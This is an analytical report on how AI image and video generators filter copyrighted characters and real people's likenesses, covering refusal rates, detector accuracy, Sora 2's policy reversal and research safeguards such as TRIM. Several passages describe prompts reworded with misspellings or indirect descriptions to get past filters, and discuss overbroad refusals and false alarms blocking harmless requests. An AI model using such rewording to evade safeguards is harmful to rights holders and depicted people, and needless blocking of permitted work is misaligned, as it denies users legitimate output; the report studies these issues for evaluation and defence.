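Titan also does not seem to have been good at choosing which descriptions to refuse. About 29% of the long descriptions it accepted gave recognisable output, almost the same as the average for all fourteen generators. A filter that chose well should leave a lower share of recognisable output among the prompts it accepts. Without its filters, however, Titan might have drawn far more protected material than the other generators, and outsiders cannot turn the filters off to check.

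### What an error code can prove

Hoag and colleagues identified refusals by a single error code for filtered content. They acknowledge that the code covers blocklisted names, prompts that a classifier flagged as risky, and finished pictures that a filter rejected. It might also cover violence or nudity, although they reviewed the prompts and found nothing overtly explicit. Testing comparable descriptions of invented characters would have shown how many refusals had nothing to do with protected material.

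According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), the service filters the prompt before making a picture, rejects it if a filter triggers, and applies further filters to any finished picture. AWS also describes input and output checks for Titan, but its examples are hate speech, profanity and violence, not characters.

Some providers also report whether they blocked the input or the output, so a future test could recover some of the information that the single code leaves out. AWS's *Error handling* explains that Nova Canvas returns an exception for a blocked prompt but an ordinary response containing an error message for a blocked picture. Runway's *Task Failures* lists separate codes for rejected inputs and rejected outputs, and warns that the last part of a code may not match the input that caused the problem. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* lists different codes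 for a celebrity in the prompt and a celebrity in the picture, as well as a category for "third-party content".

Even these codes would not prove that a blocklist exists. A language model that recognises "Wonder Woman" in the prompt would return the same input error as a blocklist, and would also refuse names more consistently than descriptions. A tester could distinguish the two by trying names too obscure to be on any list, or by misspelling known names to see whether refusals stop.

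Comparing products can sometimes show what a filter checks when the codes do not. In each of a dozen combinations of category and indirect prompt type, the refusal rates of Stability AI's three products differ by at most one percentage point. This suggests that the products share a check on the prompt. The three generators produce different pictures from the same words, so filtering based on the pictures would be unlikely to lead to such similar rates.

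The figures for Google's models need the most caution. Imagen leaves out any picture its filter rejects and gives a reason only if the developer has turned on a setting for it, which the paper's appendix on error codes does not mention. Nano Banana, Google's other generator in the test, had no code for filtered content, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors instead. Google says its Gemini image models, which include Nano Banana, may also decline in a written reply that the API marks as a normal completion. This may help explain why Nano Banana apparently refused 39% of short celebrity descriptions and 34% of long ones, but only 4% of celebrity keyword lists. Perhaps some full sentences about a person led the model to answer in words, which is not necessarily a refusal on grounds of likeness.

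### Characters, logos and celebrities

The kind of subject mattered more than the kind of indirect prompt. These are the averages over all fourteen generators for long descriptions:

| Subject | Refused | Recognisable output |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 48% |
| Logos | 2% | 31% |
| Video-game characters | 8% | 28% |
| Comic, cartoon and manga characters | 9% | 27% |
| Celebrities | 6% | 8% |

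The generators refused requests for superheroes most often, but they also drew superheroes most often. They probably drew them so often because a superhero's costume is a fixed combination of colours, emblems and equipment that people can describe and that hardly anyone else wears.

Logos had the lowest refusal rate on average, and the three strictest generators refused only 1–2% of logo prompts. The developers of those three seem to have largely left logos out of their safeguards. DALL·E 3, however, refused 24% of logo prompts, a higher rate than in any other category. It refused only 6% of long logo descriptions and 1% of logo keyword lists, so most of its logo refusals must have been for prompts that named the company.

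By contrast, the models refused few descriptions of celebrities and produced very few likenesses. Filters are not needed to explain the lack of likenesses, because the open models had none and long descriptions still produced a recognisable celebrity only 3% of the time on PixArt-Sigma, 4% on FLUX.1-dev and 12% on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

Hoag and colleagues suggest that the descriptions were too generic, that developers had removed celebrities from the training pictures or made the model unlearn their faces, or that some products alter famous faces before returning the picture. More than one of these may be true, but the example prompts fit the first explanation best. The prompts for the actor Daniel Craig mostly list features of build, hair, eyes and jaw that he shares with many men, and they get his hair colour wrong.

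The thirty-word description of Wonder Woman also gets her hair colour wrong, but it includes her tiara, her lasso and the colours of her costume. A mistake about hair matters little when the other details identify the character, whereas a face has few details that ordinary words can describe precisely.

The paper shows one picture or refusal for each of the fourteen generators and four kinds of prompt, 56 results per subject. Half of the prompts contained the name:

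| Subject | Refused | Recognisable | Not recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder Woman | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Apple logo | 4 | 34 | 18 |
| Daniel Craig | 7 | 19 | 30 |

The generators returned 41 pictures for the Wonder Woman prompts, and the detector recognised protected material in 40 of them. Only 28 of the 56 prompts named her, so at least 12 of those 40 pictures came from descriptions or keywords. For Craig, the detector found a likeness in 19 of 49 pictures. The researchers chose these two examples as illustrations, but both fit the averages.

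Prompting an open model with the actor's name can help separate the explanations. If the model then draws him, its training included his face, and the description caused the earlier failure. A low rate for generic descriptions is therefore weak evidence of how well a provider protects real people against more specific ones.

### How often the detector was wrong

All these occurrence rates depend on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that accepts pictures and text. The researchers asked it whether a picture contained any protected character, celebrity or logo, without telling it which one the prompt was meant to produce. They chose it after testing fourteen candidates on 14,809 pictures, some from the web and some from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. People had labelled 6,885 of these pictures as showing the intended subject and 7,924 as not showing it.

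The detector's accuracy was 67.7% and its F1 score was 71.3%. F1 combines the share of positives a detector finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The F1 score is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that answered "yes" to every picture in this set would get 63.5%.

From the two scores we can work out what kind of mistakes the detector made. Let $TP$ be the positives it found, $FN$ the positives it missed, and $FP$ the negatives it wrongly flagged. Accuracy gives the total number of mistakes:

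$$FP + FN = (1 - 0.677) \times 14{,}809 \approx 4{,}783$$

The definition of F1 then gives the number of positives it found:

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 4{,}783} = 0.713 \quad\Rightarrow\quad TP \approx 5{,}942$$

It therefore missed about 943 positives and wrongly flagged about 3,840 negatives:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{5{,}942}{6{,}885} \approx 86\% \qquad\qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{3{,}840}{7{,}924} \approx 48\%$$

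About 61% of the detector's positive answers were right. Rounding in the published scores could move that figure by less than a percentage point. The result agrees with the text accompanying the paper's chart of detector scores, which describes the Qwen3-VL models as having high recall but only moderate precision, and as tending to report protected material too often.

The detector's gain over earlier ones looks small in the figures, though the researchers call it substantial. Qipan Xu and colleagues tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025). Hoag and colleagues summarise those results as recall generally above 80% and precision below 60%. The two studies used different pictures, so the comparison is rough.

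A false-alarm rate of 48% sounds ruinous, but it can't apply to the main test. Suppose that a share $p$ of the generated pictures is truly recognisable, and that the detector has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$. The share of pictures it flags is then

$$q = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If the detector's false-alarm rate, $f$, were 48% on the generators' pictures, it would flag at least 48% of them even if none were recognisable. It flagged only about 30% of the pictures from indirect prompts and about 9% of those from long celebrity descriptions. The false-alarm rate must therefore have been below 48% on the generators' pictures, and at most about 9% on those from long celebrity descriptions.

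The labels probably explain much of the discrepancy. The people who checked the pictures recorded whether each one showed the *intended* subject, while the detector had to report *any* protected subject. A web search for a minor character can return a picture of a more famous one from the same series. The label for that picture would be negative, so the detector's correct "yes" would count as a false alarm.

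The effect of the detector's remaining errors on the results is uncertain. With 86% recall and no false alarms, the true share of recognisable pictures from unrefused indirect prompts would be about 34%, a little higher than the measured 30%. The true share would be 26% if the detector wrongly flagged one in ten unrecognisable pictures, and 15% if it wrongly flagged one in five.

False alarms raise the results most where few pictures are truly recognisable, so they inflate the results for descriptions more than those for names. They also make strict generators look better by comparison, because a refused prompt produces no picture for the detector to flag by mistake. Having people judge a few hundred of the generators' own pictures would have narrowed the range considerably. The researchers did not do this, though they report that the detector got most of the obvious cases in their example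 pictures right.

The test counted a picture as recognisable if it showed any protected subject, so a picture of Superman counted even if the prompt described an obscure hero. This is reasonable for measuring how often generators produce protected material, but it overstates how often they produce the subject described.

### Less famous subjects and helpful hints

Mainstream subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less mainstream ones, but generators refused prompts for them only 1.2 times as often. Hoag and colleagues had expected a larger difference in refusals, since a company that compiles a list of names would presumably start with the most famous. Western and Eastern subjects had similar rates of appearance and refusal.

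The less mainstream subjects were still not very obscure, because a small language model was able to propose them. The researchers also warn that the factor of 1.7 may be too high, because the detector is likely to recognize famous subjects more reliably. The test pictures can't be used to check this, since they included positives for only 123 of the 201 subjects, and the recall of 86% was not measured for the other 78.

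The prompts probably raised the rates. Llama received each subject's name, category and origin before writing a description, and some of that information appeared in the descriptions. The short description of the Apple logo mentions a multinational technology company with headquarters in California, and the one for Wonder Woman refers to her Amazonian heritage. Hoag and colleagues note that such hints may have caused more refusals. They add that using a language model to write the prompts may have had the same effect if the safeguards also rely on language models. But the hints also help a generator produce the right subject, which would raise the occurrence rate.

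The 27–28% rate therefore applies to descriptions written by someone who had a particular subject in mind and knew something about it. Such descriptions suit a test of deliberate evasion. Hoag and colleagues also use the indirect prompts to represent people who produce protected material by accident, but someone who wants a picture of a strong woman in armour is unlikely to mention a lasso, a tiara and the Amazons.

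## OpenAI's Sora 2 and its filters

OpenAI launched Sora 2, its generator of short videos with sound, on 30 September 2025 and reversed its policy on copyrighted characters within days. Journalists tried the product before and after the reversal, which makes it possible to follow a single product while its rules changed. Neither study did this. Users posted their videos to a shared feed in the Sora app, so studios could see many of the failures themselves.

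### From opt-out to opt-in

OpenAI initially let Sora 2 users generate a copyrighted character unless its owner had opted out, but required a living person's consent before users could generate that person. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had started telling studios and talent agencies about the opt-out only about a week earlier. Jackson reported in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (2025) that the company would not accept a blanket request covering everything a studio owned. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warned in The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025) that the policy exposed OpenAI to lawsuits.

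Within days, users had made videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario. Many were funny, but eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* describes an offensive one in which SpongeBob gives a speech as a dictator.

OpenAI reversed its policy on 3 October (Free Malaysia Today, *OpenAI to boost content owners' control for Sora AI video app*, 2025). In *Sora update #1*, chief executive Sam Altman promised character owners control "similar to the opt-in model for likeness" and a share of revenue if they let users generate their characters. He also warned that some "edge cases" would get through.

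Under the opt-out rule, OpenAI's filter only had to block the characters on its list of objections, but under the new opt-in rule it had to recognise every protected character whose owner had not agreed, including characters nobody had told OpenAI about. The opt-out rule, however, left owners to find uses of their material themselves. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told NPR in a report carried by MPR News (2025) that owners could not feasibly find every use.

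OpenAI seems to have responded by blocking broadly. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that users were struggling to generate anything without an error. Sora refused requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh. There is some reason to block these, since only their earliest versions are out of US copyright. Sora also refused a request for Dracula in Paris, which is harder to justify because he comes from an 1897 novel.

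The error message gave only "similarity to third-party content" as the reason, which doesn't tell a user what to change. A broad filter can therefore hinder ordinary users more than the people it is meant to stop, because someone making a harmless vampire video may give up, while someone who wants Pikachu has more reason to keep rewording the prompt.

### Bryan Cranston's complaint

OpenAI had required living people's consent from the beginning, but users still generated the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his permission. On 20 October Cranston, OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA, two talent agencies and an agents' association published a joint statement, reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its guardrails and agreed to deal with complaints quickly.

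OpenAI's policy already prohibited the videos, but the company failed to enforce it. A basic blocklist should have stopped any prompt that used Cranston's name, but not one that only described him or one of his roles.

OpenAI had different rules for dead public figures. It had tightened its rules for historical figures a few days earlier, after a complaint from Martin Luther King Jr.'s family. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*, the company still saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting dead public figures, but let their representatives ask it to stop. This opt-out rule was much like the one OpenAI had just abandoned for cartoon characters.

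### The checks OpenAI described

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety document published on launch day, describes checks before and after generation. Classifiers examine the prompt, and if they flag it, Sora makes no video. After generation, other checks cover the video's frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the audio. These checks include a "reasoning monitor", an AI model that OpenAI trained to apply its content policies and uses to catch what the prompt check misses. The document also mentions blocklists, which OpenAI adjusted after outside testers tried to defeat its safeguards.

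On paper, Sora 2 had both token-level and concept-level safeguards, but a monitor can enforce only the policies it is given. The system card's list of prohibited uses includes using a person's likeness without permission but doesn't mention copyrighted characters. This omission fits OpenAI's opt-out policy at the time.

OpenAI's published test results also leave out copyrighted characters and real people in ordinary scenes. The company ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that did not refuse requests, then measured how much unsafe material its safeguards blocked and how much harmless material they let through. Across six categories, they blocked 95.1% to 99.7% of the unsafe material and passed 94.6% to 99.1% of the harmless material. The categories were sexual content with a real person's likeness, sexual content without one, self-harm, violence, political persuasion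 and extremism. OpenAI therefore had a way to measure both leaks and needless refusals, which people were arguing about that October, but the system card gives no such figures for characters.

A later safety page, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), describes measures to block public figures and music that imitates living artists or existing works, and says OpenAI honours takedown requests from creators. It does not explain whether or how the output checks recognised a studio's character.

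For real people, OpenAI relied partly on a consent feature called cameo, later renamed "characters" although it had nothing to do with fictional ones. Users who recorded their own face and voice could decide who else could use them, withdraw that permission, and see every video that included them, even drafts. This design is sound for requests made through the feature, because they identify the person whose likeness is used, but a text prompt describing a person doesn't go through it. At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads showing realistic people. By March 2026, users could also upload photos of friends and family after declaring that they had those people's consent, a safeguard that depended on users telling the truth.

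Sora also marked its videos as AI-generated by attaching C2PA metadata, a standard digital record of a file's origin, and putting moving watermarks on many of them. OpenAI maintained search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. These measures can help viewers recognize a clip as artificial and help investigators afterwards, but a marked clip can still show a protected character such as SpongeBob.

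### Three reworded requests

After OpenAI switched to opt-in, 404 Media tested Sora's filters with a game, a cartoon and a streamer. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem* reports that Sora refused all three when the prompt named them, but then accepted reworded prompts.

The game was Nintendo's *Animal Crossing*. The reworded prompt reversed the two words of the title, misspelled one of them and asked for the title screen and gameplay. Sora accurately recreated one game in the series. The prompt still contained the name in an altered form, which a blocklist that allowed for such changes could have matched, so it was not an indirect prompt.

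For the cartoon, *American Dad*, the prompt described a father with a big chin and a blue suit, his two children and a grey alien, and supplied some dialogue. The result looked like a clip from the show and had its recognisable voices. Of the three prompts, only this one was truly indirect, though it happened to include "American" and "dad" in separate phrases, which may have helped the generator.

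The prompt for the streamer was not indirect either, because it combined a scrambled name with a description of what he does. The man in the video did not look exactly like the streamer, but he had the same glasses and similar hair, facial hair, voice and background.

The first result also shows that generators have become better at interpreting misspelled prompts. In the Princeton study, a single wrong letter usually stopped Playground v2.5 from drawing a character, so a misspelling that got past a filter generally didn't produce the character. Sora 2 recognized a title that was both reversed and misspelled. A filter that interprets prompts less accurately than the generator does will miss requests that the generator can fulfil, and the gap may widen as generators improve.

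Microsoft had faced a similar problem in January 2024, when sexualised AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media traced them to Microsoft's image generator, Designer, where users had got around blocked words by using misspellings, nicknames and suggestive descriptions.

The three Sora tests do not give a failure rate because 404 Media reports the prompts that worked but not how many it tried. An anonymous user also sent 404 Media videos of *South Park*, SpongeBob and *Family Guy*. The publication also counted the many clips of dead musicians and the basketball player Kobe Bryant in Sora's feed as probable filter failures. Some of those clips may have been allowed, since OpenAI's rule for dead people is more permissive.

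Outsiders also cannot tell exactly what went wrong. The reworded requests got past the prompt check, and the videos got past whatever output check applied. That output check may not have covered characters, or it may have failed to detect them. The *American Dad* clip also points to a weakness in scanning transcripts of the audio, which OpenAI says it did. A transcript records only words, so it would not show that a harmless line was spoken in a famous voice.

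### Would removing the training data fix it?

404 Media argues that better filters cannot solve the problem, because a generator can produce *Animal Crossing* only if its training data included footage of the game, and users will keep finding new ways to ask for it. The only real fix, it says, is to make the model "unlearn" the material by deleting it from the data and retraining. 404 Media thinks OpenAI probably could not do that, because Sora depends on such material to work at all.

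The first step is too strong as a general rule. A capable generator can combine elements from its training data, so a detailed enough description might produce a recognisable costume that was not in that data. The step is more convincing for the *American Dad* clip, because a short description is unlikely to produce the right voices unless the model was trained on them.

The second step leaves out output checks. However users word a request, the video must look or sound like the character to be recognisable, so a check on the finished video can catch it. 404 Media itself accepts that such checks are effective, though more expensive than checking prompts. The provider has to pay to generate a clip before it can reject it.

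404 Media also objects to OpenAI using *Family Guy* episodes as training data without permission. No output filter could resolve this objection, because the episodes would still help Sora make other videos even if it never showed anyone *Family Guy* again.

Removing characters from the model also works poorly with an opt-in policy. Altman wanted owners to license their characters and share in the revenue, which requires a model that can draw them. Owners may change their minds, and retraining a large video model each time a studio joins or leaves would be very slow and costly, whereas a provider can update a filter quickly.

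### The Disney licence and the end of Sora

In December 2025 Disney announced a three-year agreement to become OpenAI's first major licensing partner. Sora and ChatGPT's image generator would offer more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, and Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The agreement still depended on final contracts and board approvals, and the companies expected the first videos in early 2026.

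The licence covered animated, masked and creature characters but excluded actors' likenesses and voices. This exclusion would have been difficult to enforce by filtering names. Han Solo was on Disney's list in animated or illustrated form, so Sora would have had to allow a cartoon Han Solo and block one with Harrison Ford's face. Both requests could contain the same name, and a user who typed only "Han Solo" might get either version. A provider could add "animated" to the prompt, but would still need to check the video to be sure of the result.

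OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) points to Sora's heavy use of computing power at a time when AI companies were short of it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the partnership with Disney was also ending, and that the deal had been entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies use the model.

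### Seedance and newer video models

By then Hollywood had turned its attention to Seedance 2.0, a video model that TikTok's owner ByteDance launched on 12 February 2026. A clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread widely, and its maker said it took a two-line prompt. The day after the launch, Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Disney accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with "a pirated library" of Disney characters, including Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Peter Griffin from *Family Guy*. AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026) reported that ByteDance promised to "strengthen current safeguards", but the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) noted that the company did not say how. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, sent ByteDance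 its own cease-and-desist letter, the association's first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

The dispute led to an agreement on 17 August, when ByteDance and the association signed a memorandum on protecting films and television in ByteDance's video and image models, though Knapp (2026), in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, found few specifics. According to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026), the protections were already in Seedance 2.5, released in July. VN.ai's October test gives this some support. No model in the test avoided protected characters entirely, but Фильм Про reports that ByteDance's results had improved markedly since the studios' letters.

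In the same test, MiniMax H3, another Chinese video model, broke VN.ai's "brand safety" standards in 55% of cases when it started from a picture. Those standards concern famous characters in unsuitable scenes, such as violence or drug use. Better reading of prompts would not solve this problem, because a user who uploads a picture of a character does not need to name or describe it.

Newer products also make output checks harder by showing video while the model is still generating it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) explains how Runway plans to check such streams for harmful content in general. With its older models, Runway checks the whole video before showing it to the user. For live video, it will check the user's input first, send frames to a fast classifier during the stream, and stop the stream if the classifier finds a problem. It will then check the complete video before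 the user can download or share it, because a frame that seems harmless by itself may be harmful in context. However, the user can still see what the model generates until the stream stops, and could record it from the screen.

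## Filters that judge what a prompt means or a picture shows

A name blocklist cannot catch "a masked vigilante in dark armour and a cape above a gothic city", but a language model can usually recognise it as a description of Batman. The provider sends the model each prompt and asks which protected character, if any, the text describes. Because the model processes the traits together, it can recognise a combination even when each word in it is harmless. If it returns a name, the provider can refuse the request, rewrite it or put the name in the negative prompt. This check takes little compute because it runs before the image is generated, but it has to predict from the words alone what the generator will draw.

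A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can inspect the finished picture instead. It divides the picture into small patches, turns each into a vector, and processes the vectors together with a written question, such as whether the picture shows a protected character. This check doesn't depend on whether the user typed a name, misspelled it, described the character in another language or uploaded a drawing. Hoag and colleagues prompted their detector to return a yes or no, the character's usual name and its position in the picture, and to answer no if the figure was too generic to have a single name. When the detector correctly found a single protected subject, it gave the right name 89.6% of the time.

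Simpler ways of comparing pictures are unreliable for this job. In *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared generated pictures with five real pictures of Spider-Man, using raw pixel differences and LPIPS, a measure meant to match human perception. In their examples, the generated pictures that looked more like Spider-Man scored as further from the real ones. A new pose and background change nearly every pixel, even though viewers still see the same character.

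### Detecting a character, then steering away from it

That 2024 preprint is an early version of the paper that Wang and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It tests six characters: Spider-Man, Iron Man, the Hulk, Mario, Batman and Superman. GPT-4 wrote descriptions without names, and five people who knew the characters judged the pictures. The open image models received 100 descriptions per character and the commercial products 20. Prompts with names produced the character almost every time. These are the rates for descriptions on some of the models:

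| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6.6% (Iron Man) | 57.2% (Spider-Man) | 31.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 9.6% (Mario) | 93.8% (Superman) | 53.8% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 35% (Mario) | 83% (Spider-Man) | 55.8% |
| DALL·E 3 in Microsoft Designer | 43% (Batman) | 100% (Spider-Man) | 72.5% |
| Midjourney | 86% (Batman) | 100% (Spider-Man) | 93.0% |

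Most of these averages are higher than the Princeton study's, probably because all six characters are among the most famous in the world. DALL·E 3 appears twice because two companies offered it in different products. The gap of almost 17 points between those products suggests that the software around a generator affects the results, although 20 descriptions per character allow only a rough comparison.

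The safeguard that Wang and colleagues propose, TRIM, works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and rejects it if it asks for a protected character by name.
2. If the prompt passes, the generator makes a picture in the usual way.
3. GPT-4V receives the picture and a list of protected characters, and reports whether the picture infringes on any of them.
4. If it does, the generator makes a new picture with that character's name as the negative prompt.

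The third step supplies the name of the character to avoid, which the Princeton researchers had to assume. TRIM cut the average rate for descriptions from 62.6% to 2.8% on Stable Diffusion XL, and from 71.1% to zero on Kandinsky 2.1, another open model. These averages cover five characters, because the paper gives no TRIM results for Mario.

In the Princeton study, a negative prompt with the right name only halved the number of characters that descriptions produced. The difference may come from the guidance strength, which was higher here, as in the Munich Re retest. However, stronger guidance also makes pictures match their prompts less closely. The average CLIP score, which measures this match, fell from 31.67 to 29.71 on Stable Diffusion XL. Some fall is unavoidable, since the prompts describe the character that the safeguard removes.

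Putting every protected name in the negative prompt, which would let a provider skip detection, worked less well than using only the detected name when Wang and colleagues tested both for Spider-Man on Stable Diffusion XL. The rate was 42.6% with the full list and 5.8% with the detected name alone. One likely reason is that the encoding of a list of superheroes is not very close to the encoding of any one of them.

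A variant called Perp-Neg can reduce the damage to the rest of the picture. Let $d_y$ be the direction in which the user's prompt pushes the noise estimate, and $d_n$ the direction in which the unwanted name pushes it, both measured from the empty prompt. Perp-Neg steers away from only the part of $d_n$ that the user's prompt does not share:

$$d_n^{\perp} = d_n - \frac{\langle d_y, d_n\rangle}{\lVert d_y\rVert^2}\,d_y$$

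*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* tested Perp-Neg on Stable Diffusion XL and found that it suppressed five characters at least as well as an ordinary negative prompt. The average CLIP score was 31.35 with Perp-Neg, close to the 31.67 without any safeguard.

TRIM returns the second picture without checking it. Wang and colleagues also report no results for harmless prompts, so the paper doesn't show how often TRIM intervenes needlessly.

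### Why lookalikes cause false alarms

Qipan Xu and colleagues tested how often detectors wrongly flag pictures that don't infringe. They collected 200 pictures for each of five characters: Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Mario. Some pictures showed the character, and the others were lookalikes. To make the lookalikes, the researchers gave a generator a description of the character and used the character's name as a negative prompt. Ten people judged the 50 most ambiguous pictures by majority vote. Seven vision-language models then classified the pictures as infringing or not.

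The models missed few characters but wrongly flagged many lookalikes. Recall (the share of real cases found) was usually above 0.8, but precision (the share of flagged cases that were real) was mostly below 0.6. Precision varied by character, from 0.40–0.58 for Spider-Man to 0.63–0.82 for Mario.

Even these precision scores may overstate how well the detectors work. A detector that answered "yes" to everything would have a precision equal to the share of real cases in the test. If the ratios that Xu and colleagues publish are those shares, the shares were 41% for Spider-Man, 51% for Batman, 44% for Iron Man, 53% for Superman and 64% for Mario. Claude 3.5, asked without any examples, had precision of 42%, 51%, 43%, 55% and 64% for the same characters, in that order, so it seems to have flagged nearly every picture. This reading is tentative because a few other scores in the paper are too low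 to fit these shares.

Showing the models some labelled pictures first helped. Claude's precision rose to 56% for Spider-Man and 75% for Mario, and it still missed nothing. Removing the background barely changed the results, so distracting scenery was not the main problem.

Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to explain its false alarms. Its explanations cited gold armour, a moustache with overalls, a web-slinging pose, and a cape with an emblem. They conclude that the models react to single features and neglect the overall resemblance. But they had asked for "a plausible reason" for calling each picture a violation, so the explanations may not be the real causes of the errors. They suggest, but did not test, training detectors on difficult lookalikes.

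These results make it hard to close TRIM's first gap by checking the second picture too. If steering works, the second picture is a lookalike, made in much the same way as the ones these detectors wrongly flagged. A provider that checked second pictures with such a detector would throw away many acceptable ones.

### Rewriting only the risky parts of a prompt

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, try to intervene more precisely. A language model first divides the prompt into parts such as subject, scene, clothing and props. The text half of CLIP then compares each phrase $s$ with a collection $R$ of protected names and typical traits, and the highest similarity becomes the phrase's risk score:

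$$S(s) = \max_{r \in R}\,\cos\big(f(s), f(r)\big)$$

Here $f$ turns a phrase into a vector. A language model proposes replacements, starting with the riskiest phrase. The system picks the replacement that best balances lower risk with similarity to the original wording, and keeps the original if none scores well enough.

In one example, "a cheerful plumber fixing a sink" in a red cap and blue overalls became a smiling technician with a neutral-coloured cap and work uniform. That change would probably keep Mario out of the image, but it would also frustrate someone who needed a photograph of a plumber in their company's red and blue.

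Scoring each phrase separately and taking the highest score can also miss pairs that are risky only together, such as "videogame" and "plumber", which a language model that reads the whole prompt can catch.

AMCR also checks the generated picture by comparing its most relevant regions with a reference picture of the protected work, so a small copied logo should not be lost in an average over the whole image. On one collection of test pictures, the check's accuracy was 73.5%, against 43.1% for the best of three older similarity measures. On pictures from LAION, the gap was much smaller, at 59.3% against 57.3%. The system can then fine-tune the generator to avoid the reference, but Yin and colleagues support that step only with sample pictures and do not report how often protected characters still appear.

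Sarna and colleagues, whose retest of the Princeton characters appears above, took a less elaborate approach. They added what they call chain-of-thought instructions to the prompt. These told the generator to imagine a novel interpretation of the character, add a creative twist, and finally make sure that the picture was legally distinct. Human judges recognised these shares of the fifty characters:

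| Model | Name only | Name with instructions | Keywords and negative prompt | Keywords, negative prompt and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 68% | 38% | 4% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| PixArt-α | 66% | 62% | 10% | 6% |

Alone, the instructions did almost nothing on the two stronger models. In combination they helped a little, but the last two columns differ by only two to four characters, each worth two percentage points. The researchers also chose the wording after comparing several versions on Stable Diffusion 2, so that model's result may be better than it would be on new characters.

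The name "chain-of-thought" is misleading here because it normally refers to a language model working through a problem in writing before it answers. These generators write nothing and cannot inspect their own pictures, so the instructions can only change the encoding of the prompt, probably through words such as "novel" and "creative". A system with a language model that plans the picture first could carry out the steps.

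### A million pictures

False alarms matter more in a real product than in these tests, because most users are not asking for protected characters. Suppose a service makes a million pictures, and 2% of them, or 20,000, show a protected character. If its output filter had the error rates worked out above for Sony AI's detector, 86% recall and 48% false alarms, it would catch 17,200 of those pictures and miss 2,800. It would also block 470,400 of the 980,000 harmless pictures, so only about one in 28 blocked pictures would show a protected character.

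The 2% is an assumption, and the error rates come from an unusually hard test, since every picture in it came from a search or prompt for a protected subject. Everyday pictures of dogs and kitchens should cause far fewer false alarms. With recall $r$, false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $p$ of pictures that show protected characters, the share of blocked pictures that deserve it is

$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

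If recall stays at 86%, lower false-alarm rates give these results:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless pictures blocked | Blocked pictures that show a protected character |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 470,400 | 3.5% |
| 9% | 88,200 | 16% |
| 1.8% | 17,640 | 49% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 980 | 95% |

The false-alarm rate must therefore fall to about 1.8% for half of the blocked pictures to show a protected character, and to about 0.1% for nearly all of them to do so. If only 0.2% of all pictures showed a protected character, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean that about six of every seven blocked pictures were harmless. For comparison, OpenAI's filters for Sora 2 blocked between 0.9% and 5.4% of the harmless material in its tests of other kinds of content.

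The alarm rate a provider can accept also depends on what happens after an alarm. Refusals can drive customers away. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that a safety filter had started blocking whole categories of clothing and was forcing small businesses to go back to expensive photo shoots. If the system responds to an alarm only by making a second, steered picture, as in TRIM, a rate of several per cent may be tolerable. At 48%, however, the provider would have to make almost half of its pictures twice.

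### What OpenAI, Google and Amazon disclose

OpenAI gives the most detail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that examine the request before generation and a "safety reasoning model" that checks both the input and the finished picture. The company tested these safeguards with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, then measured which of the resulting violations each check would have caught:

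| Mode | Picture check | Prompt check | At least one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (685 violations) | 87.3% | 77.2% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Thinking (464 violations) | 76.9% | 47.8% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

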